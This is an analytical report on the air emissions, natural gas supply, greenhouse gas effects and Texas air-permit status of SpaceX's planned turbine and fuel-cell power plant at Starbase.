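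Michael Thomas, whose company Cleanview tracks power projects, read the permit the same way. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (2026), he describes 35 mobile turbines that would eventually be replaced by eight permanent GE frame turbines.

The emissions also fit the 7Es much better. The eight largest temporary turbines have a combined capacity of about 217 MW, so to emit 244 tons in a year they would have to release at least 0.26 pounds of NOx per MWh. That is nearly twice the average that the 458-ton estimate implies for all 35. Eight 7Es at full output would emit the same 244 tons at 0.079 pounds per MWh, which SCR could achieve.

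TechCrunch's figure therefore probably refers to the replacement turbines. The filing could cause confusion because the first group includes exactly eight TM2500s, also made by GE Vernova, but SpaceX listed those among the machines it would remove.

The 7Es could power a larger data center, since they could supply 708 MW, compared with at most 217 MW from eight of the original turbines. The difference also means that SpaceX does not plan to shrink its turbine plant much once the temporary units leave. If the 244 tons refer to the 7Es, yearly NOx emissions could stay close to the present limit for as long as those turbines run.

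### Particles, formaldehyde and the turbines' other emissions

Public discussion of the Starbase turbines has centered on NOx, but gas turbines emit other harmful substances. Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* over xAI's turbines near Memphis lists fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

EPA publishes standard emission factors for gas turbines, averaged from tests of many machines. The rough estimate below applies these factors to Starbase. It assumes that all 35 turbines run at full output all year, burn 10.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh, and have no catalyst to clean the exhaust.

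| Pollutant | EPA factor, pounds per million Btu | Estimated tons per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particles, nearly all of them PM2.5 | 0.0066 | 230 |
| Carbon monoxide | 0.015 to 0.030 | 520 to 1,030 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 0.0021 | 70 |
| Formaldehyde | 0.00071 | 24 |

These are estimates for typical turbines, and SpaceX's figures could differ considerably. Actual emissions should be lower because the NOx limit restricts how much the turbines can run. At 54% of their maximum production, they would emit about 125 tons of particles and 13 tons of formaldehyde.

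An oxidation catalyst would reduce the formaldehyde further, often removing most of it, and would also cut the carbon monoxide. It would do little about the particles, and neither would SCR, whose leftover ammonia could add some. A low NOx figure is therefore a poorer guide to PM2.5 than to any of the other pollutants. The fuel cells should emit very few particles, because they burn very little fuel and their filters remove the sulfur first.

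### Bloom's claims and its critics

Bloom's most specific environmental claim concerns Project Jupiter, whose developer withdrew its applications for gas turbines in April 2026 and applied to install Bloom's fuel cells instead. Bloom expects the change to cut NOx emissions by about 92% compared with the original plan for turbines and diesel generators, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Project Jupiter Ditches Gas Turbines for Fuel Cell Microgrid to Power AI*.

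The Albuquerque Journal reported that the original plan included 41 turbines in two groups, projected to emit 248.9 and 249.97 tons of NOx a year. A 92% cut from the combined total would leave about 40 tons, although Bloom's comparison also counts the diesel generators. SpaceX's figures imply a larger gap of 96% to 98% per megawatt-hour. Bloom's NOx claim is therefore believable, and Сизов also concludes that the cells pollute much less than turbines. Both comparisons rest on projections, and nobody has measured the emissions of a fuel-cell plant as large as the one SpaceX proposes.

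The climate advantage is much smaller. Even with fuel cells, Project Jupiter's developer asked for permission to emit 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, almost 30% less than before, according to *Project Jupiter unveils less polluting power plan* (2026).

Some critics object to the total pollution, however clean each megawatt-hour may be. CleanTechnica's *Giant Data Center in New Mexico Will Be Powered by Fuel Cells* (2026) reports the objections of Kacey Hovden, a lawyer at the New Mexico Environmental Law Center. She pointed out that the air around Project Jupiter already fails federal standards and that nearby communities have long lived with polluting industries. Brownsville's air quality may differ, but her point about total pollution applies there too. The fuel cells would add 57 tons of NOx to whatever the turbines emit, unless they replace the turbines. The fuel cells would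 also emit more than three times as much organic vapor as NOx, and both help form ozone.

In *Setting the Record Straight on Fuel Cells and Toxic Chemicals*, Josh Pitcock, a senior vice president at Oracle, says that fuel cells do not create toxic chemicals (Pitcock, 2026). As a general statement, this is hard to reconcile with the emissions projected in SpaceX's application, which include carbon monoxide, which is poisonous, and volatile organic compounds, some of which are toxic. Whether the projected amounts would harm anyone depends on how concentrated they are when people breathe them.

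Besides sulfur, the filters trap small amounts of benzene, a cancer-causing compound found in natural gas. When Bloom went public in 2018, it told investors that the used filters can count as hazardous waste and that EPA had disputed its earlier way of handling them. Because the benzene comes from the gas, this does not contradict Pitcock's claim about what fuel cells create. But at Starbase, someone would have to replace and dispose of the filters for more than 13,000 units.

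### What happens as the cells wear out

Bloom's case for using less gas depends on its fuel cells' efficiency. *Apple, Home Depot Turn to Bloom Energy as Its Tech Advances* (Fortune, 2016) reports a Bloom vice president's statement that the company's newest fuel cell was 65% efficient, up from 48% for its first. At 65%, a fuel cell needs a little over half as much gas per megawatt-hour as a turbine at 35%.

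That figure is for new equipment. Years of high heat change the materials inside a cell and raise its electrical resistance, so it turns more of the fuel's energy into heat and less into electricity. If a cell's efficiency fell from 65% to 54%, it would burn 20% more gas for the same output. A large plant can reduce this effect by replacing some cells every year, so that old and new ones run together.

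The cell stacks, the removable blocks that contain the ceramic cells, are commonly assumed to last about five years. At that rate, SpaceX would have to replace about 860 MW of stacks every year, more than the combined capacity of its temporary turbines. That is 17% to 22% of Bloom's target for yearly production. The cabinets can last longer, but the old stacks would regularly leave ceramic and metal waste to recycle or discard.

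Wear also makes the carbon monoxide projection less certain. SpaceX projects that the fuel cells will emit 245 tons a year, and an increase of just over 2% would bring that to 250, the level at which stricter federal rules could apply. Ordinary aging could cause that increase if SpaceX based its projection on new cells. If it used the worst performance it expects before replacement, actual emissions should usually be lower than projected.

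## Gas supply and greenhouse gas emissions

At full output, SpaceX's fuel cells would use about 0.7 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, nearly as much as would go to Texas LNG, one of two gas export terminals planned at the Port of Brownsville. SpaceX has not said publicly where its gas would come from.

### From megawatts to cubic feet

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it needs to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Bloom Energy's *325 kW Energy Server* (2026), the data sheet for the company's current model, gives a range of 5,811 to 7,127 Btu per kilowatt-hour. These figures correspond to efficiencies of 65% and 53%. (Dividing a kilowatt-hour's 3,412 Btu by those percentages gives lower numbers, because Bloom's efficiencies leave out the heat carried off by water vapor. Gas is sold by its full energy content, which is about 11% higher.)

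With a heat rate of 6,500 Btu, near the middle of the range, the calculation for the fuel cells is:

1. 4.3 million kilowatts × 24 hours = 103.2 million kilowatt-hours a day
2. 103.2 million kilowatt-hours × 6,500 Btu = 671 billion Btu a day
3. 671 billion Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot of gas = about 0.65 Bcf a day

The middle of the range is probably too low for a plant that runs for years. In an earlier brochure for a 325-kilowatt unit, Bloom Energy (2025) gives an average lifetime efficiency of 54%, or almost 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. The table uses that figure as the long-run case. For the turbines, it uses heat rates typical of their types.

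| Equipment at full output | Heat rate, Btu per kWh | Gas per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel cells, new | 5,811 | 0.58 Bcf |
| Fuel cells, lifetime average | About 7,000 | 0.70 Bcf |
| Fuel cells, lowest rated efficiency | 7,127 | 0.71 Bcf |
| 35 temporary turbines | About 10,500 | 0.18 Bcf |
| Eight permanent turbines | About 11,100 | 0.18 Bcf |

If the fuel cells and one set of turbines ran together at full output, the site would need almost 0.9 Bcf of gas a day. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 35 Bcf Texas produces daily, so the state has enough gas.

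In December 2025 the consultancy RBN Energy told an industry panel that it expected data centers to add about 1.2 Bcf a day of gas demand in Texas and Louisiana over five years, according to LDC Gas Forums' *Data centers to lift US gas demand but LNG looms larger* (2025). Starbase alone could account for nearly three-quarters of that. Either the forecast was too low or SpaceX will build much less than 4.3 GW by 2030. Data center delays are common. David Bellman of the analytics company SynMax Intelligence told the same panel that, judging by satellite images, only about 12 of the 25 GW of data centers planned for 2026 were on schedule.

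### The pipelines that reach the port

Most of the gas would probably come through Agua Dulce, a pipeline hub near Corpus Christi. According to RBN Energy, more than 7.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day flows through the hub from the Permian Basin in West Texas and the Eagle Ford field in South Texas. Two large pipeline systems link the area around the hub to the Port of Brownsville, and a third, much smaller line would start at the port.

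| Pipeline | Capacity per day | Main customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valley Crossing | 2.6 Bcf | Mexico's state power company |
| Valley Crossing expansion | About 0.72 Bcf | Texas LNG |
| Rio Bravo | Up to 4.5 Bcf | Rio Grande LNG |
| Starpipe | Not disclosed | SpaceX's rockets |

Valley Crossing runs 160 miles from Agua Dulce to the port and connects offshore with a pipeline to Mexico. Its owner, the Canadian company Enbridge, has agreed to expand it and supply Texas LNG for at least 20 years, Energy Job Shop reports. The expansion includes more compressors and a 10-mile branch to the terminal.

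Rio Bravo is a new 138-mile line for the larger terminal, Rio Grande LNG. The terminal's developer, NextDecade, was aiming to have the pipeline in service in the second half of 2026, according to EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Enbridge is developing this line too, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest Gas Pipeline Buildout Since 2008 Propels Trump Energy Push*. SpaceX would therefore have to deal mainly with Enbridge to get a large supply at the port.

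The plant site borders the port, so distance should not be much of a problem, but securing pipeline capacity is harder. Pipeline companies sell firm service, which reserves space for a customer every day, and interruptible service, which lets a customer use whatever space others leave. Long-term customers have reserved most of the firm space on these lines. Interruptible space may be plentiful for a few years, because Mexico has often taken less gas than Valley Crossing can carry and Rio Grande LNG will start its processing units one at a time. Relying on it would be risky for a plant with no grid connection, however, since the space could disappear on days when demand for gas is high.

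### No disclosed supply contract

Voltgrid News found no description of a gas supply for the 4.3 GW of fuel cells and concluded that "the constraint is fuel, not wires." SpaceX also has not announced a gas supplier or a connecting line for the turbines, which already have a permit. It may have a private contract, since companies often keep fuel deals confidential, but a new pipeline within Texas would need a permit from the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator.

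Other developers have announced their gas supply arrangements early. In February 2025, the pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to provide CloudBurst with up to 450,000 million Btu of firm gas a day for a data center planned near San Marcos, Texas. The deal depended on CloudBurst's final investment decision, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer signs deal to provide natural gas to proposed data center* (2025). SpaceX's fuel cells would need 600,000 to 735,000 million Btu a day, 33% to 63% more than CloudBurst's maximum.

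A request of that size might not impress a pipeline company. Stadler, a speaker at an industry forum in December 2025, said he would soon lose interest in a customer who simply asked for enough gas for 5 GW, because data centers grow in phases. Another speaker, Seale, explained why pipeline companies insist on long contracts: "We have to be underwritten to go build big pieces of pipe" (LDC Gas Forums' *US data centers face growing pains in securing natural gas pipeline capacity* (2025)). SpaceX has more money than most data center developers, but it would still have to commit to buying gas for many years, perhaps before it knew how much of the plant it would build.

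Pipelines can also be delayed. Energy Transfer's line to Project Jupiter in New Mexico will open in early 2027 at the earliest, according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026). Starbase, however, is near large pipelines, and a short branch within Texas should involve less federal review than an interstate line.

### SpaceX's own pipeline and wells

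SpaceX is already building a gas business in South Texas to fuel its rockets. Its Starship burns methane, which hundreds of tanker trucks now deliver for each launch. Reuters' *SpaceX plans to build ‘Starpipe’ natural gas pipeline to fuel Starship rockets* (2026) describes an eight-mile pipeline that the company planned to start building in July and to have in service by 26 January. It would carry gas from the port to the launch facilities, where SpaceX wants to build a plant to turn it into liquid methane.

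Starpipe, as SpaceX has described it, would probably not reach the power plant. The plant site is about 13 miles west of the launch pad, so an eight-mile line to the launch facilities would start a few miles east of the plant and carry gas away from it. SpaceX could build a branch or a second line from the same source. Stan Lindsey, an oil and gas consultant, told Reuters that Starpipe could draw gas from the Valley Crossing expansion, which would run close to Starpipe's starting point.

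The pipe is bigger than the rockets need today. A launch uses about 630,000 gallons of liquid methane, equivalent to roughly 0.05 Bcf of gas, and SpaceX may launch 25 times a year. That comes to 1.3 Bcf a year, which the fuel cells would use in two days. A 16-inch line of this length could carry very roughly 0.3 to 0.5 Bcf a day at ordinary pipeline pressures, which would be enough for the turbines but not for all the fuel cells. The spare capacity does not prove that SpaceX had a power plant in mind, because Musk hopes eventually to launch thousands of times a year and a wider pipe costs relatively little extra.

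SpaceX has also sought its own gas supply. In January 2021, a lawyer for its affiliate Lone Star Mineral Development told a Railroad Commission hearing that the company hoped to reopen two inactive wells near the launch site and use their methane for the rocket facility, according to UTRGV Rider, a student newspaper. KRGV's *SpaceX leases land near Boca Chica site* (2021) described the target as an 806-acre oil and gas lease. Dallas Petroleum Group also claimed the wells, but the commission later voted 3–0 to make Lone Star the operator, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Wins SpaceX Starbase Land Dispute in Texas Regulator Vote*.

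Since 2023, SpaceX has signed more than 100 oil and gas leases with Texas landowners. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in June 2026 that the company was looking into drilling. Texas Drilling's *Lone Star Mineral Developmt, LLC Oil Wells and Leases* lists two leases in Cameron County, both named La Pita, under the name of SpaceX's affiliate. A lease gives only the right to drill and is little evidence of how much gas is underground.

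Local wells are unlikely to supply enough gas for the plant. Even if each new well produced 10 million cubic feet a day, which would be very good for this part of Texas, the fuel cells would need 70 wells, and SpaceX would have to keep drilling more as their output declined. Lindsey thought gas production would be hard, though not impossible, for a company with no experience of it.

SpaceX ran into the same difficulty in 2021, when it proposed a 250 MW gas plant at the launch site, along with at least five wells. Saleem pointed out in *As SpaceX Gears up To Build Natural Gas-Related Infrastructure* that the nearest productive gas field was at least 70 miles away and that SpaceX had not mentioned a pipeline. He also reported that SpaceX estimated the plant's greenhouse gas emissions at 9,858 metric tons a year, while a blogger called ESG Hound calculated more than a million.

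Both figures can be right, but only for plants that run for very different amounts of time. A 250 MW gas plant running all year would emit about a million metric tons, while SpaceX's estimate would cover only around 90 hours at full output. SpaceX dropped the plant before the Federal Aviation Administration finished its environmental review in 2022, but the dispute is still relevant because any annual estimate for Starbase depends just as heavily on how much the machines run.

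SpaceX's reasons for owning pipelines may also apply to the power plant. The company has also proposed a 32-mile gas line to its launch sites in Florida. In Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets*, Ted Kury, an energy economist at the University of Florida, said the company probably wants more control over supply and price. He said a company that rents space on another firm's pipeline is "at the mercy of the contract" and may face large legal bills to enforce it if the pipeline is sold. SpaceX would have even more reason to want that control for an AI plant that needed gas around the clock. But a short private line would still depend on Enbridge's system, or another large one, to bring the gas to Brownsville.

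### Competition from exporters, and prices

Both export terminals will cool natural gas into liquid (LNG) and load it onto ships. Their pipelines can carry more than 5 billion cubic feet a day in total, about seven times what the fuel cells would use. Most of the terminals' buyers are overseas, so SpaceX would compete with customers in Europe and Asia for gas from the same Texas fields.

New pipelines will ease some of this pressure. Blackcomb, a 365-mile line due to open in the third quarter of 2026, can bring 2.5 Bcf a day from West Texas to Agua Dulce. Energy Connects reported that pipelines scheduled for 2026 would add about 18 Bcf a day of capacity along the Gulf Coast. That total overstates the extra supply at Agua Dulce, because some of the pipelines, including Rio Bravo, carry gas away from there.

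Jack Weixel, an analyst at East Daley Analytics, expects US gas demand to grow by as much as 25 Bcf a day by 2030, including about 5 Bcf a day from AI data centers, according to Argus Media's *US gas demand may grow 25 Bcf/d by 2030* (2025). On that forecast, LNG would affect prices much more than data centers would. Weixel told data center developers in December 2025 that much of the gas production had "already been spoken for", although he thought supply was ample at the time.

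Nobody has published an estimate of how much Starbase would raise gas prices. The national effect should be small, because the plant would use less than 1% of US gas production. The effect could be larger in South Texas, since the fuel cells' demand equals about 9% of the flow that RBN Energy reported at Agua Dulce. Any price increase there would raise households' gas and electricity bills, but demand from the export terminals would make it hard to tell how much of the increase SpaceX had caused.

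SpaceX would be very exposed to gas prices. At an illustrative price of $3.50 per million Btu, gas for the fuel cells would cost about $920 million a year, and each $1 increase in that price would add $264 million a year. A long-term contract could limit that risk.

### Winter storms

Texas's gas supply is least reliable in the cold weather when Texans need it most. During the storm of February 2021, the state's gas production fell by almost half within days because water froze in wells and pipes and power cuts stopped equipment that the gas system needed. Spot prices in parts of Texas rose above $100 per million Btu. At $100, the fuel cells at Starbase would use about $72 million of gas a day.

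A firm pipeline contract would help, but it only reserves pipeline capacity, so the plant could still lose supply if wells froze. State rules also put homes and hospitals ahead of industrial customers when gas runs short. Gas exporters could help during a freeze by cutting their own consumption and selling the gas locally, as some did in 2021.

A drop in pipeline pressure would affect the fuel cells less than the turbines, because Bloom's units need gas at only 12 to 18 pounds per square inch, while turbines typically need several hundred. Neither can run without gas, and storing enough on site would be difficult. The liquid methane needed for ten Starship launches would keep the fuel cells at full output for less than a day.

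SpaceX could also turn off some of its computers. Pausing AI training is expensive but not dangerous, and it would leave more gas for others. Texas can order many large grid customers to reduce their electricity use in an emergency, but this authority would not cover a data center that never connected to the grid.

### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide emissions from both turbines and fuel cells are proportional to the amount of gas they use. EPA's standard factor is 53.06 kilograms per million Btu. Multiplying this by Bloom's heat rates gives 308 to 378 kilograms per MWh, the range given in Bloom's brochure.

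At full output, the fuel cells would produce 37.7 million MWh a year and emit between 11.6 and 14.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. At their average lifetime efficiency, they would emit 14 million metric tons a year, about as much as three million typical American cars.

| Case | Carbon dioxide per MWh | Metric tons per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel cells, new, full output | 308 kg | 11.6 million |
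| Fuel cells, lifetime average, full output | 371 kg | 14.0 million |
| Fuel cells, lifetime average, 70% output | 371 kg | 9.8 million |
| Temporary turbines, full output | 557 kg | 3.7 million |
| Temporary turbines, 54% output | 557 kg | 2.0 million |
| Permanent turbines, full output | 589 kg | 3.7 million |

The 70% case may be more realistic because data centers rarely draw all the power available to them and SpaceX would need some spare units. The 54% case reflects the NOx limit on the temporary turbines, if the 458-ton estimate is right. The permanent turbines could probably run all year within a similar limit. Replacing the temporary units could therefore almost double the turbines' carbon dioxide emissions without increasing their NOx.

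Electricity on the Texas grid produced an average of about 333 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh in 2023, according to EPA data. New fuel cells would emit slightly less than this, but over their lifetime they would average 11% more, and the turbines about 67% more. Power lines lose around 5% of the electricity they carry, which narrows the gap a little, but the grid's average should fall as solar power grows.

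The comparison changes if a new data center's grid power came mostly from gas plants, as it often would at night. A modern combined-cycle plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more electricity, emits roughly 350 to 400 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh. At that rate, the fuel cells would emit about as much per MWh as the grid, and the turbines would still emit clearly more.

Bloom also advertises a total efficiency above 90%, which counts useful heat as well as electricity. SpaceX could reach that figure only if it used the heat. Some of the heat could run chillers to cool the computers, but SpaceX has not announced plans to install them.

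### Methane that leaks on the way

Some gas escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines before it reaches a customer. It is mostly methane, which warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and more than 80 times as much over 20 years. SpaceX's emissions would not include these leaks, because they would happen on other companies' property.

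Measured leakage varies widely. *Quantifying methane emissions from the largest oil-producing basin in the United States from space* (Zhang et al., 2020) used satellite data from 2018 and 2019 to estimate that the Permian lost 3.7% of the gas it produced. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) found losses of 0.75% to 9.63% in surveys across six regions, with an average of about 3%. Leakage in the Permian has probably fallen since these measurements, so the table also includes lower rates. The table assumes the fuel cells run at full output with their average lifetime efficiency and use about 4.8 million metric tons of methane a year.

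| Share of gas lost | Methane leaked, metric tons per year | Total warming effect over 100 years | Total warming effect over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 14.0 million | 14.0 million |
| 1% | 48,000 | 15.4 million | 18.0 million |
| 2% | 98,000 | 16.9 million | 22.1 million |
| 3.7% | 184,000 | 19.5 million | 29.2 million |

The last two columns combine the plant's carbon dioxide with the leaked methane, expressed as the metric tons of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. At the highest leakage rate, the methane would more than double the plant's warming effect over 20 years.

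These totals may attribute too much methane to SpaceX. Many Permian wells exist mainly for their oil, so some of the leakage could reasonably be attributed to the oil. Companies there also sometimes burn off gas they cannot sell, and a new customer could use some of it. Gas power on the grid has the same leakage problem, so leakage is not an argument specifically against generating the power on site. However, the less efficient turbines would cause about 50% more leakage per MWh than the fuel cells.

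### The greenhouse gas rules that remain

No federal or Texas rule appears to limit how much carbon dioxide the Starbase plant could emit. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, known as the endangerment finding, and the vehicle standards that depended on it. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in court.

EPA's repeal of its 2024 carbon standards for new gas turbines, proposed in 2025, made limited difference to Starbase. The standards apply only to turbines that can sell more than 25 MW to the grid, so they would not cover a plant with no grid connection. They also do not apply to fuel cells, which are not turbines.

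Large sources of air pollution go through a stricter federal permit process called major-source review. EPA has required plants in that review to use the best available controls for greenhouse gases if they emit enough of them. The repeal puts this requirement in doubt, and a 2013 Texas law directs TCEQ to drop its own greenhouse gas permit rules if federal law no longer requires them. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, greenhouse gases alone cannot bring a plant into the review, so even 14 million tons of carbon dioxide would not trigger it, although 250 tons of carbon monoxide could.

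EPA's 2024 methane standards for oil and gas companies could reduce leaks from the wells and compressor stations that supply the plant, although the agency has postponed several deadlines. Congress has delayed a separate federal fee on excess methane until 2034.

Finding out how much greenhouse gas the plant emits could become difficult. Federal rules have required most facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year to report their emissions, but in September 2025 EPA proposed ending this requirement for power plants and most other sources. EIA collects fuel data from power plants that connect to the grid, so Starbase might not have to report to EIA either. Without those reports, the public would have to estimate the plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its gas deliveries or permit records.

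## The air permits and the 250-ton threshold

SpaceX paid $900 to register its turbines under a permit that TCEQ had written years earlier, and the agency approved the registration in 69 days. The company qualified for this quick route by agreeing to limit the turbines' NOx emissions to 248.86 tons a year. A plant that could emit 250 tons would need a federal review, which can take years. SpaceX's fuel cells would add 57 tons on the same land, so the next decision depends on whether TCEQ counts the two plants together.

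### Two routes to a permit

Anyone building a new source of air pollution in Texas needs TCEQ's authorization before starting work. One form of authorization is a standard permit, a set of conditions that the agency writes for a whole type of equipment. A company whose equipment meets the conditions can register to use the permit without TCEQ setting separate limits for the site.

Major sources cannot use standard permits. In areas that meet federal air standards, a major source is generally a site that could emit at least 250 tons a year of one regulated pollutant. It needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit, which TCEQ issues under federal rules. The review usually goes like this:

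1. The company proposes the best available control technology for each pollutant under review, taking cost into account.
2. It uses a computer model to predict how the exhaust would spread. The results must show that the plant would not break national air standards or worsen clean air by more than a set amount.
3. TCEQ publishes a draft permit and takes comments. In the review of a gas plant at Baytown, near Houston, the company had to put the draft on public view (TCEQ (2020)).
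4. People whom the plant would affect can request a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial.
5. TCEQ's commissioners decide, and either side can go to court.

If a plant crosses the threshold for one pollutant, the review also covers any others it would emit in significant amounts. *Preliminary Air Permit* lists nine pollutants or groups of pollutants under review for a Texas gas plant with optional carbon capture, including fine particles (PM2.5) and greenhouse gases. At Starbase, 250 tons of NOx could therefore lead to a review of PM2.5 as well.

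The threshold is 100 tons for certain types of plant, including large fossil-fuel plants that generate electricity with steam. The turbine diagram in SpaceX's registration shows no steam system, so the 250-ton threshold applies. The difference gives SpaceX an incentive not to use the exhaust heat to make steam and more electricity. Doing so would burn less gas per megawatt-hour, but the plant could then face the 100-ton threshold.

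Texas also has case-by-case permits for smaller sources that do not fit a standard permit, so a plant can get an individual review without being a major source. For these permits, TCEQ can require exhaust modeling, air monitoring or stack tests under *30 Tex. Admin. Code § 116.111*.

### The permit for the turbines

The 956 Report found that SpaceX registered the turbines under the Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units. The current version, TCEQ's *Amended Air Quality Standard Permit for Electric Generating Units* (2007), covers turbines, engines and fuel cells. All of SpaceX's turbines are larger than 10 MW, and the permit's central condition limits units above that size to 0.14 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour if they run more than 300 hours a year.

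The owner must also burn low-sulfur gas, record each unit's operating hours and recertify its NOx emissions at least every three years. To recertify, the owner can follow a manufacturer-certified maintenance schedule instead of testing the exhaust. The permit sets no numerical limits for carbon monoxide, PM2.5 or formaldehyde. It also exempts generators from a general Texas rule for standard permits, which limits pollutants that have no national air standard, such as formaldehyde.

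When TCEQ first issued the permit in 2001, the state's Public Utility Commission expected "small electric generating units" to become attractive to customers who wanted an alternative to large central power plants. But the permit does not limit the number of units or their combined capacity. In 2007 the agency wrote that it had not designed the permit for every configuration or for "unusual operating scenarios". The permit's conditions do not exclude a 748 MW plant with no grid connection, though such a plant might seem unusual.

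Solar Turbines, which makes 18 of the 35 temporary units SpaceX plans to use, helped shape the rules. In 2006 it asked TCEQ to apply the NOx limits only near full load. The agency did not go that far, but it gave turbines running below 80% of capacity the option of meeting a looser limit, set in pounds per hour and based on what they could emit at full output. A turbine at half load could then release twice as much NOx per megawatt-hour and still comply. This could matter at Starbase, where the turbines might have to adjust their output to the computers' changing demand.

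### How TCEQ checked that the permit was safe

TCEQ has not had to model how exhaust from the Starbase turbines would spread over Brownsville. When it amended the standard permit in 2007, it relied on modeling from permits for power plants of 50 to 2,000 MW, which had shown that the plants met all national air standards. It also argued that a limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour was as strict as the best available controls for large gas plants.

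Starbase's size is within that range, which is some reassurance. But trailer-mounted turbines often have shorter stacks than large power plants, so their exhaust can reach the ground nearby in higher concentrations. The review also predates the one-hour standard that EPA added in 2010 for nitrogen dioxide, one of the gases in NOx. In the exhaust of SpaceX's turbines, 0.14 pounds corresponds to about 3.6 ppm of NOx, while TCEQ has since held another gas plant to 2 ppm.

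A newer Texas permit has much more detailed protections for people living nearby. TCEQ's *Air Quality Standard Permit for Natural Gas Electric Generating Units* (2025) covers only engines, allows at most six per site, and limits each to 400 hours a year. Menendez's *Air Quality Analysis Report* (2024) describes the generic modeling TCEQ used to decide how many engines a site could have and how far they should be from the property line. Six engines must be at least 900 feet away, even though their combined NOx emissions can't reach 2 tons a year. The older permit allows Starbase more than 100 times as much NOx and requires no minimum distance.

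SpaceX could not have used the newer permit because it excludes turbines. TCEQ introduced it as an alternative to the older permit, which stayed in force.

The fuel-cell application probably relies on the older permit too, since that permit names fuel cells as eligible equipment and the newer one covers only engines. Walton and 凤凰网 say only that the application is for an air permit. SpaceX projects about 0.003 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour, far below the older permit's limit. Carbon monoxide is the tighter constraint, at a projected 245 tons a year. The standard permit has no carbon monoxide limit of its own, so the 250-ton threshold would be the main limit.

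### Who gets a say

Texans could comment on the standard permit itself in 2006. TCEQ published notices in the Texas Register and in newspapers in Austin, Houston and Dallas, then held a meeting in Austin on the last day for comments. Most of the written comments came from businesses and trade groups, and none came from a residents' group. A company that registers a power plant under the permit today does not have to notify its neighbors or hold a hearing.

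Texas holds hearings for some standard permits. *TCEQ Sets Fall Slate of Public Meetings and Hearings on Texas Permits* (2026) lists one on 29 September for a concrete plant in Cedar Park, near Austin. The state could therefore give neighbors of large gas plants a hearing without putting every project through the full federal review.

Residents of Brownsville may get a chance to comment later, on a federal operating permit. Any site that could emit 100 tons a year of a major pollutant needs one, and it gathers all the site's air rules into one document. SpaceX would generally have to apply within a year of starting the plant. EPA can object to an operating permit, and residents can petition it to object. But the turbines would already be running, and this kind of permit mainly enforces existing limits.

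### What a full review can achieve

The full process can take much longer, as it did for a gas export terminal at Port Arthur, near the Louisiana border. According to the Fifth Circuit in *Port Arthur Cmty Actn Netwk v. TCEQ* (2025), Port Arthur LNG applied in 2019, and TCEQ issued a draft permit in June 2020. A community group requested a contested case hearing, which took place in February 2022, and the commissioners granted the permit that September.

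The hearing let the group challenge the company's pollution controls. Port Arthur LNG had proposed limits of 9 ppm of NOx and 25 ppm of carbon monoxide for some of its turbines. The group pointed out that Rio Grande LNG, at the Port of Brownsville, had a permit with lower limits for the same turbines. Two administrative law judges agreed and recommended limits of 5 and 15 ppm.

The commissioners rejected the recommendation because Rio Grande LNG was not yet operating, so nobody had shown that it could meet its limits. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court supported their reading of the law, holding that a pollution control must already have worked in practice before Texas can treat it as the best available. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then ruled against the community group.

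| | SpaceX's turbines (standard permit) | Port Arthur LNG (full federal review) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modeling | None required for the site | Required for the site |
| NOx controls | 0.14 pounds per MWh, or about 3.6 ppm | Best available controls, which TCEQ set at 9 ppm for the disputed turbines |
| Public comment | In 2006, on the standard permit itself | On the draft permit |
| Hearing | None | Contested case hearing |
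| Time to approval | 69 days | About three years |

The standard permit sets a stricter limit on NOx concentration than Port Arthur's permit, although the Port Arthur turbines serve a different purpose. A full review could also have let SpaceX emit more than 250 tons a year, because such a review has no fixed yearly maximum. Brownsville mainly lost a site-specific model of the pollution, a review of the other pollutants and the chance to question SpaceX's evidence.

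### Where the 458 tons come from

The unexplained estimate of 458 tons of NOx a year for the 35 turbines almost certainly comes from the standard permit's limit of 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour. At full output all year, the turbines would generate 6.55 million megawatt-hours and, at that limit, emit 458.5 tons of NOx.

The figure is therefore a calculated maximum for NOx emissions if the turbines run at full output and meet that limit. Their actual emission rate could be lower. If they emitted exactly 0.14 pounds per megawatt-hour, the yearly cap would allow 54% of a full year's output (248.86 ÷ 458.5), or about 4,750 hours at full load. A plant running at full load from 1 January would reach the cap in mid-July. At half that emission rate, it could run at full load all year.

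The same calculation gives 434 tons for the eight permanent turbines. To stay at the reported 244 tons, they would have to run at about 56% of their maximum output or have exhaust well below the permit's limit.

### How the cap works

Federal law classifies a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the most it could release if it ran all year. An enforceable limit on emissions or operating hours lowers that potential. Engineers use the term "synthetic minor" for a plant that stays below the threshold because of such a limit.

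Regulators accept these caps because they can reduce pollution. Without them, a generator that ran for a few hundred hours a year might need the same review as one that ran continuously. The caps also give SpaceX a reason to clean its exhaust, since lower emissions per megawatt-hour would let it generate more electricity within the limit.

Under Texas rules, the maximum emissions a company states when registering for a standard permit become binding conditions. Inspectors can compare the plant's operating records with its emission rates, normally over any 12 consecutive months. If SpaceX exceeded the cap, TCEQ or EPA could seek penalties, and residents could sue under the federal Clean Air Act.

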